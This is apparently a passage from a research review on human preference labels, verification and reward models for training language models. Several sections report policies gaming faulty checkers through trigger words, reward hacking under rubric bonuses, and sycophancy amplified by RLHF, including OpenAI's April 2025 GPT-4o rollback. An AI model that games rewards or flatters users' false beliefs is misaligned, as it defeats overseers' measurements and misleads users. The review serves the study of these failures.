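Much disagreement among raters does not need correcting. When three experts judged 100 pairs from Search Arena, they agreed with the users' votes on 68%, not counting ties. Miroyan and colleagues do not regard the other 32% as mistakes, because only the person who wrote the prompt knows what they wanted. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk review research that found annotators' beliefs and identities affect what they label as toxic. In some of that work, models that preserve information about individual annotators' views do better on subjective tasks than models trained on the majority vote.

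Such differences persist however many labels are collected, but more labels give a more precise measure of the balance of opinion in the pool. That is useful if the pool resembles the eventual users. If it doesn't, the difference between the two groups acts as a shared bias. Asking the same pool to check facts would not remove that bias, so recruiting different raters would help more.

Some errors come from vague instructions. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third easy to act on. Each can be consistent, so asking the same rater again won't reveal the difference, and the average of their labels may match nobody's idea of a good response. Defining the term more clearly costs far less than verifying labels.

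The preference for long answers shows how hard it can be to separate taste from error. Search Arena users favoured longer responses, with a coefficient of 0.33 overall but 0.16 for plain factual questions. The weaker preference for factual questions is partly sensible, since someone asking for a date doesn't need a long answer. Hou and colleagues found no significant preference for length in the votes of researchers on SciArena. Checking claims removes the part of a length preference that comes from mistaking detail for accuracy, but not the part that comes from wanting detail.

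Bias from presentation is easier to deal with. *SciArena* had models write in plain text and used another model to make the formatting consistent, so raters could not favour a response for its bullet points. A developer can do this cheaply for every pair, without paying anyone to check the labels.

Raters can also differ in how readily they trust a machine. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators corrected labels that an AI system had suggested. Those with a more favourable view of AI left more of its mistakes uncorrected, even though the task was objective. The comparison covers only the minority of annotators who answered a survey on attitudes to AI, but non-respondents performed much like the AI enthusiasts. If most raters in a pool trust the AI too much, a majority vote will not remove its mistakes. Checking each suggestion against evidence would, but these raters are the least likely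 to do it.

### Stress as a possible shared cause

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that working conditions could bias raters in the same direction. People who spend long periods with distressing material might come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional approval. This is still a hypothesis, and the evidence that such work strains people comes mostly from content moderation.

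They suppose that raters give 20% of labels under strain, and that strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting response. The overall preference for that response then rises by 3 points, for example from 50% to 53%, which adds about 0.12 to the Bradley-Terry score difference.

Shared conditions can also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. If raters work in groups of n and ρ is the correlation between judgements within a group, the effective number of independent raters is

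number of raters / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If 1,000 raters give one label each, and errors within each group of 200 raters have a correlation of 0.1, the average of their labels is only about as precise as the average of 48 independent labels. The correlation is invented, but the same calculation applies to anything raters in a group share, including a vendor's training or an ambiguous guideline. Adding raters from other vendors could therefore improve precision more than adding the same number from the existing groups.

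Auditors would check whether raters' preferences drift during a working session or after a run of distressing prompts, after controlling for changes in topic, model and guidelines. Stable preferences would count against the hypothesis. The most direct test is whether raters' taste for comforting responses grows with exposure, but this requires records of individual raters, which companies do not publish. Outsiders can test whether finished models are unusually comforting on distressing topics, but a company might have designed them that way. Even if the effect is real, fact-checking would do little to correct it, because a comforting response and a reserved one can both be accurate.

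## What policy training does with a wrong reward

If a rater slightly favours agreeable answers, policy training can turn that preference into normal behaviour, because the policy writes the responses that the reward model scores. If the reward model overrates flattery, the policy can get a higher reward by flattering in every response. It can't exploit random errors in the same way, because nothing it writes makes them more likely.

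The best-controlled evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program called a checker replaces the reward model. The checker compares an answer with a reference or runs tests on code, and gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Researchers can start with a checker that is always right, add a single kind of error and measure how the policy's true accuracy changes. They can't do this with human preferences, because no rater is always right.

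### Random errors mostly slow training down

A false positive is a reward for a wrong response, and a false negative is a missing reward for a correct one. If both happen at random, at rates FP and FN, a correct response earns 1 − FN on average and a wrong one earns FP. The difference is

J = 1 − FP − FN

RLVR algorithms often sample several responses to each prompt and reinforce those that earn more than the group's average, so learning depends on how much more reward correct responses earn on average than incorrect ones. Random errors shrink this difference, J, without changing its direction. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that learning slows as J falls, stops when J is 0, and reverses when J is negative. If both kinds of error occur at the same rate e, then J = 1 − 2e, the same factor by which random flips weaken preference labels.

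*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 57,000 maths problems and reversed the rewards of every response to a random share of them. With 40% of problems reversed, J is 0.2, yet accuracy on the benchmark MATH-500 rose from 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% under correct rewards. With 50% reversed, J is 0 and training failed.

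This is weaker evidence for tolerance than it looks, because much of the gain didn't depend on correct rewards. When the same team rewarded the model only for using phrases such as "We know that", without checking any answers, accuracy still peaked at 70.2%. The model may also have seen some of the test before. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of checker errors, cites a finding that a related Qwen maths model could complete 55% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete only 4%. Llama-3.1-8B also tolerated less noise in Lv and colleagues' experiment. Its training collapsed when the rewards were reversed on 30% of questions, although a J of 0.4 predicts only slower learning. Of the 46 studies in the review that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model.

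Tolerance for errors also depends on how they are spread. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models to write short Python programs and reversed some of the test results. When they reversed the results for whole groups, meaning all responses to a prompt, in 20% of cases, the average score of an 8-billion-parameter model stayed within 1 percentage point of the clean result (95% confidence interval: a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8). When they instead reversed 10% of results separately for each response, the best scores fell by 3 to 5 points in one or two runs per setting. Reversing a whole group reverses its training signal, but the correctly scored groups outweigh it. Separate reversals also change how the responses within a group compare with one another.

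RLHF normally includes a KL penalty, which Lv and colleagues left out, and this penalty can make the accuracy lost to random errors permanent. With the penalty, the best possible policy multiplies the starting model's odds of a correct answer by exp(J/τ), where τ is the penalty's weight. If the starting model is right 20% of the time and τ is 0.25, training leads to 93% accuracy with a perfect checker (J = 1) but only 55% with a J of 0.4, however long it lasts. A developer who knows J can offset this by lowering τ in proportion to J.

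### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic errors in the same checker in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. The task was to add and subtract decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so a perfect checker was easy to write. They introduced one error pattern at a time into the checker, trained two models for 500 steps, and tested them on 500 new sums. The table gives the share of correct answers.

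| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
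| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. A delay can still lower the final score if training ends before the model catches up, which may be why OLMo reached only 80.0% when the checker rejected half of its correct answers at random.

Systematic false negatives did little harm because a policy can get around them only by giving correct answers in another form. In an extreme version, the checker rejected every correct answer in English. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repetitive text that made the language detector fail. Both models still had to get the sum right to earn a reward, so their accuracy kept improving.

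Systematic false positives let a policy earn rewards without being right. When the checker accepted approximate answers, nearly every response earned a reward after about 50 steps. If all the responses in a group receive the same reward, none is above average, so the policy has nothing left to learn from. Accuracy therefore stopped rising but did not fall, which Egashira and colleagues call a plateau. Rewarding the word "Certainly" had a similar effect, because the policy put it in front of mostly sound arithmetic.

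Rewarding the word "python" destroyed the policy's ability to do the arithmetic task. The policy began to write code-like text followed by an invented output, rather than adding the word to a normal answer, and training reinforced this whole way of answering.

### Why some triggers do more harm

Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage to predict which triggers cause a collapse. They take each response's true reward, subtract the average true reward of its group, and divide by the group's standard deviation. The conditional advantage is the average of the results over all responses that contain the trigger.

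Suppose one of four responses to a question is correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. A word that appears in the correct response and one wrong response has a conditional advantage of 0.58, while a word that appears only in wrong responses has a conditional advantage of −0.58. A checker that rewards the second word trains the policy to write more like its wrong answers.

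The team tested 51 three-word phrases as triggers, with a separate training run for each. Four of them illustrate the pattern:

| Phrase | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

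Phrases with a positive conditional advantage became common along with correct answers and then caused a plateau. Phrases with a negative one were harmless if rare, because the policy dropped them early in training, but could be disastrous if frequent. The words "reason step by" came from the prompt, and the policy ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering.

The checker's error rate at the start of training therefore poorly predicts the harm. In one experiment, the team accepted approximate answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. This halved the range of wrong answers that passed, yet final accuracy was lower than when errors in both directions passed, probably because the policy learned to overestimate or underestimate. The harm also depends on the policy. One instruction-tuned model never wrote "python" during training, so rewarding the word made no difference.

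The same experiments suggest that correcting a faulty reward only part of the time can prevent much of the damage. When the checker rewarded "python" only half of the time, the policies didn't exploit it and learned almost normally. Using the perfect checker on every tenth training step turned the plateaus into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. The policies usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. If a perfect check costs ten times as much as a faulty one, using it on every tenth step multiplies the total cost of checking by 1.9, and using it on every second step by 5.5.

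Checkers with natural errors show the same difference between errors that a policy can trigger and those it can't. Gupta and Joshi describe an AI judge that tended to accept stock opening phrases. After a policy was trained against it, 94% of the policy's outputs consisted of such a phrase. With another judge, five of ten training runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers. By contrast, when the tests for a set of programming problems let some wrong programs through, training inflated the measured reward by 8.4 points but hardly changed accuracy on new problems. The policy had found no general way to produce wrong programs that passed the tests. A policy sometimes does find one, as in Wen and colleagues' study, where the reward was a pair of simple tests.

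Wrong reference answers are systematic too, but a policy can't choose which questions it gets. In one study from the review, researchers replaced reference answers with the model's own mistakes. Accuracy fell gradually, by 1.5 points when they replaced 10% of the answers and by 9.8 points when they replaced all of them. For preference labels, this suggests that a mistake about one topic, such as vaccine storage, does less damage than a preference for a certain tone, because the policy can use that tone in every answer.

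### From checkers to learned reward models

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested biases closer to those of human raters. An AI judge scored responses against a list of criteria, and the researchers added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a response had one chosen feature: certain words, good wishes to the user, self-praise or a particular layout. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with each bonus on two datasets, one on following instructions and one on health questions.

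The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight cases, after 68 to 478 training steps. It took at least 460 steps to exploit features that had mostly accompanied poor responses early in training, but at most 116 steps to exploit three of the four features that were about equally common in good and poor responses. This is worrying for preference labels because many qualities that mislead raters, such as detail, citations and a clear structure, often accompany good answers. On a health benchmark, the policy scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without the bonus, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise on health questions.

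The tolerance for random errors carries over less well to reward models. In Plesner and colleagues' experiments, the same program could pass on one occasion and fail on the next, so the errors averaged out during training. A reward model always gives the same text the same score. If random label errors leave it with too strong a preference for length, as in Wu's experiment, the error in the reward is systematic, and the policy can exploit it by writing longer responses. That a policy can learn from a checker with 40% random errors therefore doesn't mean that a reward model can safely learn from labels with the same error rate.

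Plateaus may also be less common with learned reward models. A checker's reward has a maximum of 1, and learning stops when every response gets it. A reward model's score usually has no fixed maximum, so a policy that already flatters the user in every response may score even higher by flattering more. The KL penalty limits this but does not guarantee a plateau at an acceptable level of quality.

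Lv and colleagues directly tested how a reward model's accuracy affects policy training. They trained a reward model on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences on open-ended questions, and used versions of it with 85%, 75% and 65% accuracy to train policies. GPT-4o then compared the policies' responses to 200 prompts. The win rate of the policy trained with the 85% version exceeded its loss rate by only 4 percentage points against the policy from the 75% version, but by 25 points against the policy from the 65% version. The drop from 85% to 75% accuracy therefore did little harm, though the researchers note that training tolerated reward errors less well than in mathematics.

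This experiment provides little evidence about shared bias. The less accurate versions had simply learned less from the same labels, and their scores varied less, which by itself weakens training. If the raters behind HelpSteer3 favoured confident answers, all three versions could have learned that preference, and the most accurate one might have learned it best, since the test labels came from the same kind of raters.

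A reward model's measured accuracy may also become out of date during training, because the policy starts producing responses unlike those the raters judged. Gupta and Joshi report that one checker without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. That comparison didn't involve policy training, but it suggests that an error rate measured on today's responses underestimates the error rate on a better policy's responses.

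### How a small preference for agreement grows

Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with a user's beliefs even when they are false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace how it can grow from a slight bias in labels into a policy's usual behaviour. They consider prompts in which the user expresses a false belief, and pairs in which one response agrees with the user and the other corrects them. Their bias statistic is

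B = average of log(P(agreeing response preferred) / P(correcting response preferred))

If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices, B is the average reward of agreeing responses minus that of correcting ones. If, in each pair of agreeing and correcting responses, 62% of raters choose the agreeing one, the reward model learns to score agreement about 0.5 points higher than correction.

Training then amplifies this gap. The best policy under a KL penalty weights each response by exp(reward/τ). If all agreeing responses have the same lead in reward, the result is

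odds of agreeing after training = odds before × exp(lead / τ)

Suppose the starting model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time and agreement has a reward lead of 0.5. After training, the policy agrees 29% of the time with τ = 1, 65% with τ = 0.25 and 97% with τ = 0.1. In all three cases, raters preferred agreement 62% of the time. A starting model that almost never accepts the false belief is much safer under moderate optimisation, because training can only reweight responses that the model already produces.

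When rewards vary among the agreeing responses, the average gap predicts the direction of change only under light optimisation. Suppose that raters compare ten agreeing responses with the same correction. For nine of them, 60% of raters prefer the agreeing response, but the tenth contains such an obvious falsehood that only 1% do. The average gap B is then slightly negative (−0.09), so the reward model scores correction higher on average. But the other nine agreeing responses still score higher than the correction, so best-of-N selection with a large N would nearly always choose one of them. A developer who has raters check only the most blatant falsehoods could therefore remove the average bias and still end up with a sycophantic policy.

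Shapira and colleagues measured how common such gaps are, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses, and three public reward models trained on human preferences scored them. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. Because the correcting responses scored higher on most prompts, a developer who looked only at the average over all prompts could miss the problem.

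The gap on each prompt predicted the effect of optimisation. As N grew, best-of-N selection chose sycophantic responses more often on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and less often where it favoured correction. These responses came from a different model than the one used to measure the gaps, so the result isn't an artefact of one model's writing. A policy trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the model it started from.

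Part of the measured gap may reflect style. The instructions that produced agreeing responses may also have made them warmer or less hedged, and the researchers didn't control for length or sentiment. The three reward models are also small (0.4 to 7 billion parameters), and commercial developers may use better ones. These limitations explain the best-of-N result less easily, but that result also doesn't show whether the reward models favoured agreement itself or a style that goes with it.

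Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response endorses a false belief. In the example with a constant lead of 0.5, a penalty of 0.5 would stop training from increasing sycophancy and otherwise change the policy as little as possible. Applying the penalty requires reliably detecting agreement and knowing which beliefs are false. A fact-checker could check the belief in each prompt once, and the result would apply to every response. That could cost much less than checking every pair, but it would miss false claims that the model introduces itself. The team derived the penalty mathematically and did not test it, although they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

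They also suspect, though they have not tested this either, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt labels the responses. A user who holds a false belief may prefer a response that agrees with it, whereas an independent rater is less likely to hold that belief. If they are right, feedback from a chatbot's users is an especially risky source of unverified labels.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

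OpenAI used such feedback in an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The company released the update over April 24 and 25, 2025. By April 27, it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

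According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company says the update changed memory and the freshness of the training data, among other things, and added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI is much less certain about the cause than about what it changed. Its "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. It believed the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift, since users sometimes favour agreeable responses. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a general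 effect. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI more directly blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback". The case fits Shapira and colleagues' explanation, but neither statement reports training the model without the thumbs data for comparison, so the case doesn't prove that user ratings caused the problem.

OpenAI's tests before the release are better documented. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and a small trial suggested that users liked the model. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but they did not specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation in its release process, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. It weighed the users' positive response against the experts' unease and released the model, which it later called the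 wrong decision.

The user trial was a poor check for sycophancy. Such trials measure thumbs ratings, choices between two responses and how much people use the product, so they partly repeat the signal OpenAI had just added to training. If users reward agreement, a more agreeable model will do well in both training and the trial. The expert testers were more useful because they judged the model by OpenAI's written standards for its behaviour, which discourage sycophancy, and not only by whether they liked its answers.

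After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, and that problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality could block a release even when user trials looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and change how it uses feedback so that users' long-term satisfaction counts for more. Neither statement mentions fact-checking the responses that users rate.

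Fact-checking could have prevented part of the harm. If the nurse had written "I think it's 72 hours" and given a thumbs-up to a response that agreed, a rater with the storage guide would have reversed that label. The same is true of any false belief that a source can settle, including those in most of the prompts in Shapira and colleagues' experiments. But a response that praises a mediocre poem or encourages an angry user to resign that afternoon may contain no false statement, so a rater who checks every claim could still prefer it. To label those pairs well, a developer would need raters who did not write the prompt and who follow a written standard for when to disagree with a user.

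## What large preference datasets show

Two projects from 2025 trained reward models on millions of preference pairs, and their results seem to conflict. *Skywork-Reward-V2* found that 12 million unverified pairs added almost nothing, while labels from raters who checked the responses brought large gains. Wang, Lin and colleagues found that reward models kept improving on many tests as the number of forum votes grew to 15 million. The two projects used different kinds of unverified labels, different model sizes and different tests, which may explain much of the conflict.

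### Verified labels as a guide for AI judges

The Skywork team collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. In over 99% of them, AI models had written the prompt, the responses or both. The team wanted to find and fix the wrong labels without paying people to check every pair.

The first stage covered about a million pairs in eight rounds, each with four steps:

1. Raters labelled a small share of the pairs after checking facts and code.
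2. AI models labelled many more. For each pair, they first saw up to eight similar pairs with verified labels.
3. The team trained a reward model on the AI labels and tested it on the verified ones.
4. The test results determined which pairs to label next. For each verified pair that the model got wrong, the team looked up eight similar new pairs. Otherwise it looked up 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, where p is the probability the model gave to the verified label. A p of 60% led to four new pairs and a p of 95% to only one.

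The verified labels in this loop serve mainly as examples and as a test set, so each one can influence many AI labels.

The second stage used no raters. The team trained another reward model on the verified labels alone and used it to filter tens of millions of pairs. A pair kept its original label if both this model and either the AI judges or the best reward model from the first stage agreed with it. The final training set had 26 million pairs.

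People who judged a sample agreed with 86% of the labels the filter kept and 92% of those it reversed. With two older reward models as the filter, the figures were 71% and 60%. Used alone, the model trained only on verified labels did nearly as well as the filter (84% and 88%) and better than the best first-stage model (78% and 79%). These results favour verified labels, though the people judging the sample may have followed the same guidelines as the raters.

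### Why 12 million pairs added so little

The team measured the value of each step on an early version of the data with 16 million pairs. The table gives average benchmark scores for models trained on the seed data (about 80,000 pairs from an older Skywork dataset) and for models trained after all eight rounds of the first stage.

| Labels used for training | Seed data | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
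| Original labels | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Labels filtered by AI, without guidance from verified labels | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Labels filtered with verified labels as a guide | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| The same, plus rejected pairs with their labels reversed | 73.0 | 83.0 |

Adding 12 million more pairs with their original labels in the second stage produced a model no better than the one trained on the seed data. With filtered labels, the second stage brought the largest gains.

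The paper puts the benefit of human guidance at 8 to 9 points, but that figure includes the reversed pairs. Without those pairs, the gap between filtering with and without verified labels is 4.8 points.

The 12 million pairs also provide little evidence about raters who only read the responses. The pipeline assigned every pair with an original human label to the first stage, so the pairs in the second stage had labels from AI models or automatic rules. Their failure is evidence against collecting more such labels. Pooling many sources may also have done harm, since the team noticed in early trials that reward models trained on conflicting preferences tended to learn superficial features such as text format.

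An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 290,000 curated pairs beat the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. *Skywork-Reward-V2* presents this as evidence that quality matters more than volume. But *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that the 70-billion-parameter model was trained on about 80,000 pairs, so the new model used more than three times as many labels, and people had verified only some of them.

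Among older models, InternLM2-7B-Reward was trained on over 2.4 million human and AI labels but averages 65.2% on the seven benchmarks in the Skywork paper, while Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, from the first Skywork series, was trained on 80,000 selected pairs and averages 69.1%. The two were built on different base models, so the data may not explain the whole difference.

### The experiment on checking

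In the experiment most relevant to a buyer of labels, the same raters labelled three sets of pairs, each under different conditions, and the team trained a reward model with each set of labels. The model trained only on seed data scored 71.0.

| What the raters had | Gain in average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two responses | 0.4 points |
| Also an AI-written description of the task and guidelines for judging it | 1.1 points |
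| Also search engines and AI models, with checks required for facts and code | 3.2 points |

The three sets had similar mixes of topics. Before the raters started, the team trained a model on each set, and the models differed by at most 0.6 points. The gain from reading alone is smaller than that and could be zero. The 2.1-point difference between the last two rows is harder to attribute to the choice of pairs.

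This is good evidence that checking improves labels, but the team did not hold labeling effort constant, and the paper gives neither the size of the sets nor the hours spent. As a rough estimate, if the gain grew in proportion to the number of labels, raters who only read would have to label eight times as many pairs to add 3.2 points. Gains usually grow more slowly than that, so the real number would be higher. A moderate check of short responses takes perhaps 4 to 11 times as long as reading them, which would make checking competitive. But if the true gain from reading is 1 point rather than 0.4, about three times as many labels could be enough, and reading alone might be the better use of raters' time.

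The 3.2-point gain may also include effects other than checking. Raters in the third condition could consult AI models, whose opinions may have improved their judgement even when they looked nothing up. They could also discard pairs when they couldn't tell which response was better, so part of the gain may come from removing ambiguous pairs. The rest of the pipeline stayed in place, so if the new labels served as examples for the AI judges, part of the gain comes from better AI labels.

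The choice of benchmarks also favours checking. Several of the seven consist largely of pairs in which one response is objectively right:

- **PPE** has one part with votes from Chatbot Arena and another with maths, coding, science and instruction-following tasks whose answers a program or answer key can check.
- **JudgeBench** has difficult pairs of correct and incorrect answers.
- **RM-Bench** tests whether a model notices small errors, including cases where the wrong response is longer or better formatted.
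- **RMB** covers everyday helpfulness and harmlessness, with labels mostly from GPT-4.
- **RewardBench** and *RewardBench 2* mix chat, safety and reasoning. PPE's two parts count separately, which makes seven.

The paper reports only the average for this experiment, so the gain could have come mostly from the tests with correct answers. But the finished models also improved on tests without them. The main 8-billion-parameter model agreed with 77.3% of PPE's Arena votes, compared with 64.2% for the previous best open model. A Llama policy trained with it averaged 40.9 on four chat benchmarks, compared with 34.4 for a policy trained with an older 27-billion-parameter reward model. These results support the pipeline as a whole but don't show how much the checking contributed.

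### How often people and AI models matched the verified labels

The team also labelled the verified pairs again in four ways and counted how often the new label matched the verified one.

| Who labelled | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| AI models with human curation and similar verified examples | 93% | 84% |

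If the verified labels are correct and the errors in the others are random, a label with error rate e is worth (1 − 2e)² verified labels. On a close objective pair, that is 0.25 for a label from AI models alone, 0.38 for one from people without AI tools, and 0.74 for one from AI models given verified examples. A modest number of verified labels, used as examples, can therefore make many unverified labels much more valuable.

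The best method probably looks somewhat better here than it is. The examples come from the same verified labels used as the standard, so an AI judge can learn the raters' habits along with the facts. The raters also used AI models to reach their verdicts. If raters and AI judges both trusted a leaflet that didn't apply, as in the vaccine pair, their shared mistake would count as agreement in the table.

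The improvement on subjective pairs fits this concern. The examples raised agreement from 77% to 84%, although these pairs often have no correct answer. The AI models probably became better at predicting what this team prefers. That is useful to a developer who wants a consistent standard, but it doesn't mean the models' judgments are correct.

### Fifteen million votes

Wang, Lin and colleagues built their dataset from StackExchange without hiring raters. They paired two random answers to each question and counted the asker's acceptance of an answer as an extra vote. They trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on these pairs and tracked the models' loss on 12 test sets as the amount of training data grew.

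The results depended on what the tests measured:

- **Flawed answers.** These tests include responses with inserted factual errors and well-written responses that miss the question. The loss fell steadily for all three model sizes.
- **Objective tasks.** On six tests of coding, maths, knowledge and instruction-following, the smallest model did not improve on any. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones. Only the largest improved on all six.
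- **Subjective judgements.** On Arena votes, expert ratings and GPT-4's preferences, more data did not help a model of any size.

Model size may therefore explain part of the conflict with the Skywork results. Skywork's models had at most 8 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter model also improved little on objective tasks when trained on millions of StackExchange votes.

Voters favored long answers, and the models at first exaggerated this bias. Early in training, a model was right on 82% of pairs in which voters preferred the longer answer but on only 57% of those in which they preferred the shorter one. The first figure then stayed about the same, while the second rose with the logarithm of the number of pairs. More data therefore reduced the models' excess preference for length, as it should also reduce the excess that random errors caused in Wu's experiment. But the models' choices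 were still more closely tied to length than the votes were, and nothing in the results suggests that more votes can remove the voters' own bias.

Length also explains part of the failure on subjective tests. As the models came to score long answers less favorably, they agreed less with judges who liked long answers. After adjustment for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on most of these tests, but neither improved with more data.

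### The same number of votes from three forums

Before choosing StackExchange, Wang, Lin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. They also tried removing pairs that a strong existing reward model ranked in the opposite order to the vote. The table gives accuracies as percentages.

| Source of votes | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | PPE, Arena votes | PPE, correct answers |
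|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 77.0 | 60.7 | 59.5 | 55.1 | 59.4 |
| Quora | 69.0 | 60.9 | 66.1 | 60.2 | 57.7 |
| Quora, filtered | 85.4 | 74.4 | 76.1 | 62.2 | 62.9 |
| StackExchange | 84.4 | 72.5 | 76.7 | 62.8 | 62.1 |
| StackExchange, filtered | 84.9 | 73.5 | 76.3 | 63.5 | 64.1 |

With equal numbers of labels, StackExchange did better than the other forums on every benchmark, by more than 10 points on some. The researchers credit its stricter quality control. Its voters may also have checked answers more often, since programmers sometimes run the code before voting. If so, some of these votes are closer to verified labels than to quick impressions, and StackExchange's success doesn't show that unchecked votes are good enough.

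Filtering almost closed the gap for Quora but hardly changed the results for StackExchange. A developer with poor votes can therefore get much of the benefit of better ones by filtering with an existing reward model, without hiring raters, although someone first had to produce good labels to train that model.

The researchers argue that the removed votes express real preferences and shouldn't be treated as noise, and that filtering replaces those preferences with the reward model's own. That may be right for matters of style. But the removed StackExchange votes are a poor guide to correctness, since models trained only on those pairs chose the wrong answer 64 to 65% of the time on PPE's questions with correct answers.

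Training on pairs with larger vote margins did not reliably improve reward models. Models trained on pairs with a margin of one or two votes matched 63.1% of Arena votes, compared with 62.5% for a margin of eleven or more. The larger margin was better on RewardBench (85.2% against 79.9%) and worse on RM-Bench (71.1% against 75.2%). A wide margin is roughly what a developer would get by asking many quick raters about the same pair, although vote counts also depend on how many people saw an answer. The result therefore agrees with the theoretical case for labelling new pairs rather than collecting more labels on the same ones.

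### Votes first, careful labels afterwards

The votes were most useful as a first stage of training, before a smaller dataset. Wang, Lin and colleagues further trained the model trained on 15 million votes, using one of three smaller preference datasets. For comparison, they trained the same base model on each dataset without the votes. The table shows the 72-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on PPE's five tests with correct answers.

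| Dataset | Pairs | Without votes | With votes first | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | 65.5% | 70.8% | 5.3 points |
| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 68.0% | 71.6% | 3.6 points |
| RLHFlow, a mixture of sources | 800,000 | 73.5% | 74.8% | 1.3 points |

Training on the votes and 7,000 pairs labelled by trained people gave a better result than training on 100,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4 without the votes. The benefit shrank as the second dataset grew. It also depended on the model, and the 7-billion-parameter version gained only 0.8 points on the same tests with HelpSteer2.

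More StackExchange data had brought no improvement on Arena votes, but the large model still gained 1.9 points there with HelpSteer2. The model had apparently learned something useful about answers from the StackExchange data, which the smaller dataset could then adapt to people's preferences in chat.

A developer who can afford only a few thousand careful labels may therefore benefit a good deal from free votes. But training a 72-billion-parameter model on 15 million pairs takes a lot of computing power. The comparison model did not get an equal amount of extra training on other text, so some of the gain could come from the additional training on questions and answers rather than from the votes.

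### Several raters per pair

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a different way to improve labels, used in HelpSteer3, a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA. Three to five people independently judged each of 40,476 pairs, and over 6,400 people took part in total. Labellers needed a relevant degree for science questions, software engineering experience for code, and fluency for other languages.

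Raters first scored each response for correctness, clarity and other qualities, and ticked boxes for faults such as incorrect information. They then gave a preference on a six-step scale, from one response being "much better" to the other being "much better", with a short justification. The guidelines encouraged them to search the web but banned AI tools. Since searching was optional, the dataset mixes verified and unverified labels without recording which are which.

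For each pair, the team averaged the three ratings that agreed most. It dropped the pair if those three were more than two points apart or if any rater had called both responses invalid. The remaining ratings agree closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The team acknowledges that much of this agreement comes from selecting ratings this way.

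Selecting for agreement can discard the ratings that were checked. Suppose three of five raters skim a pair like the vaccine example and choose the polished response, while the other two read the leaflet and choose the correct one. The rule keeps the three quick ratings and discards the two verified ones. The guidelines also excluded requests for medical, legal and financial advice, where such mistakes can be especially harmful.

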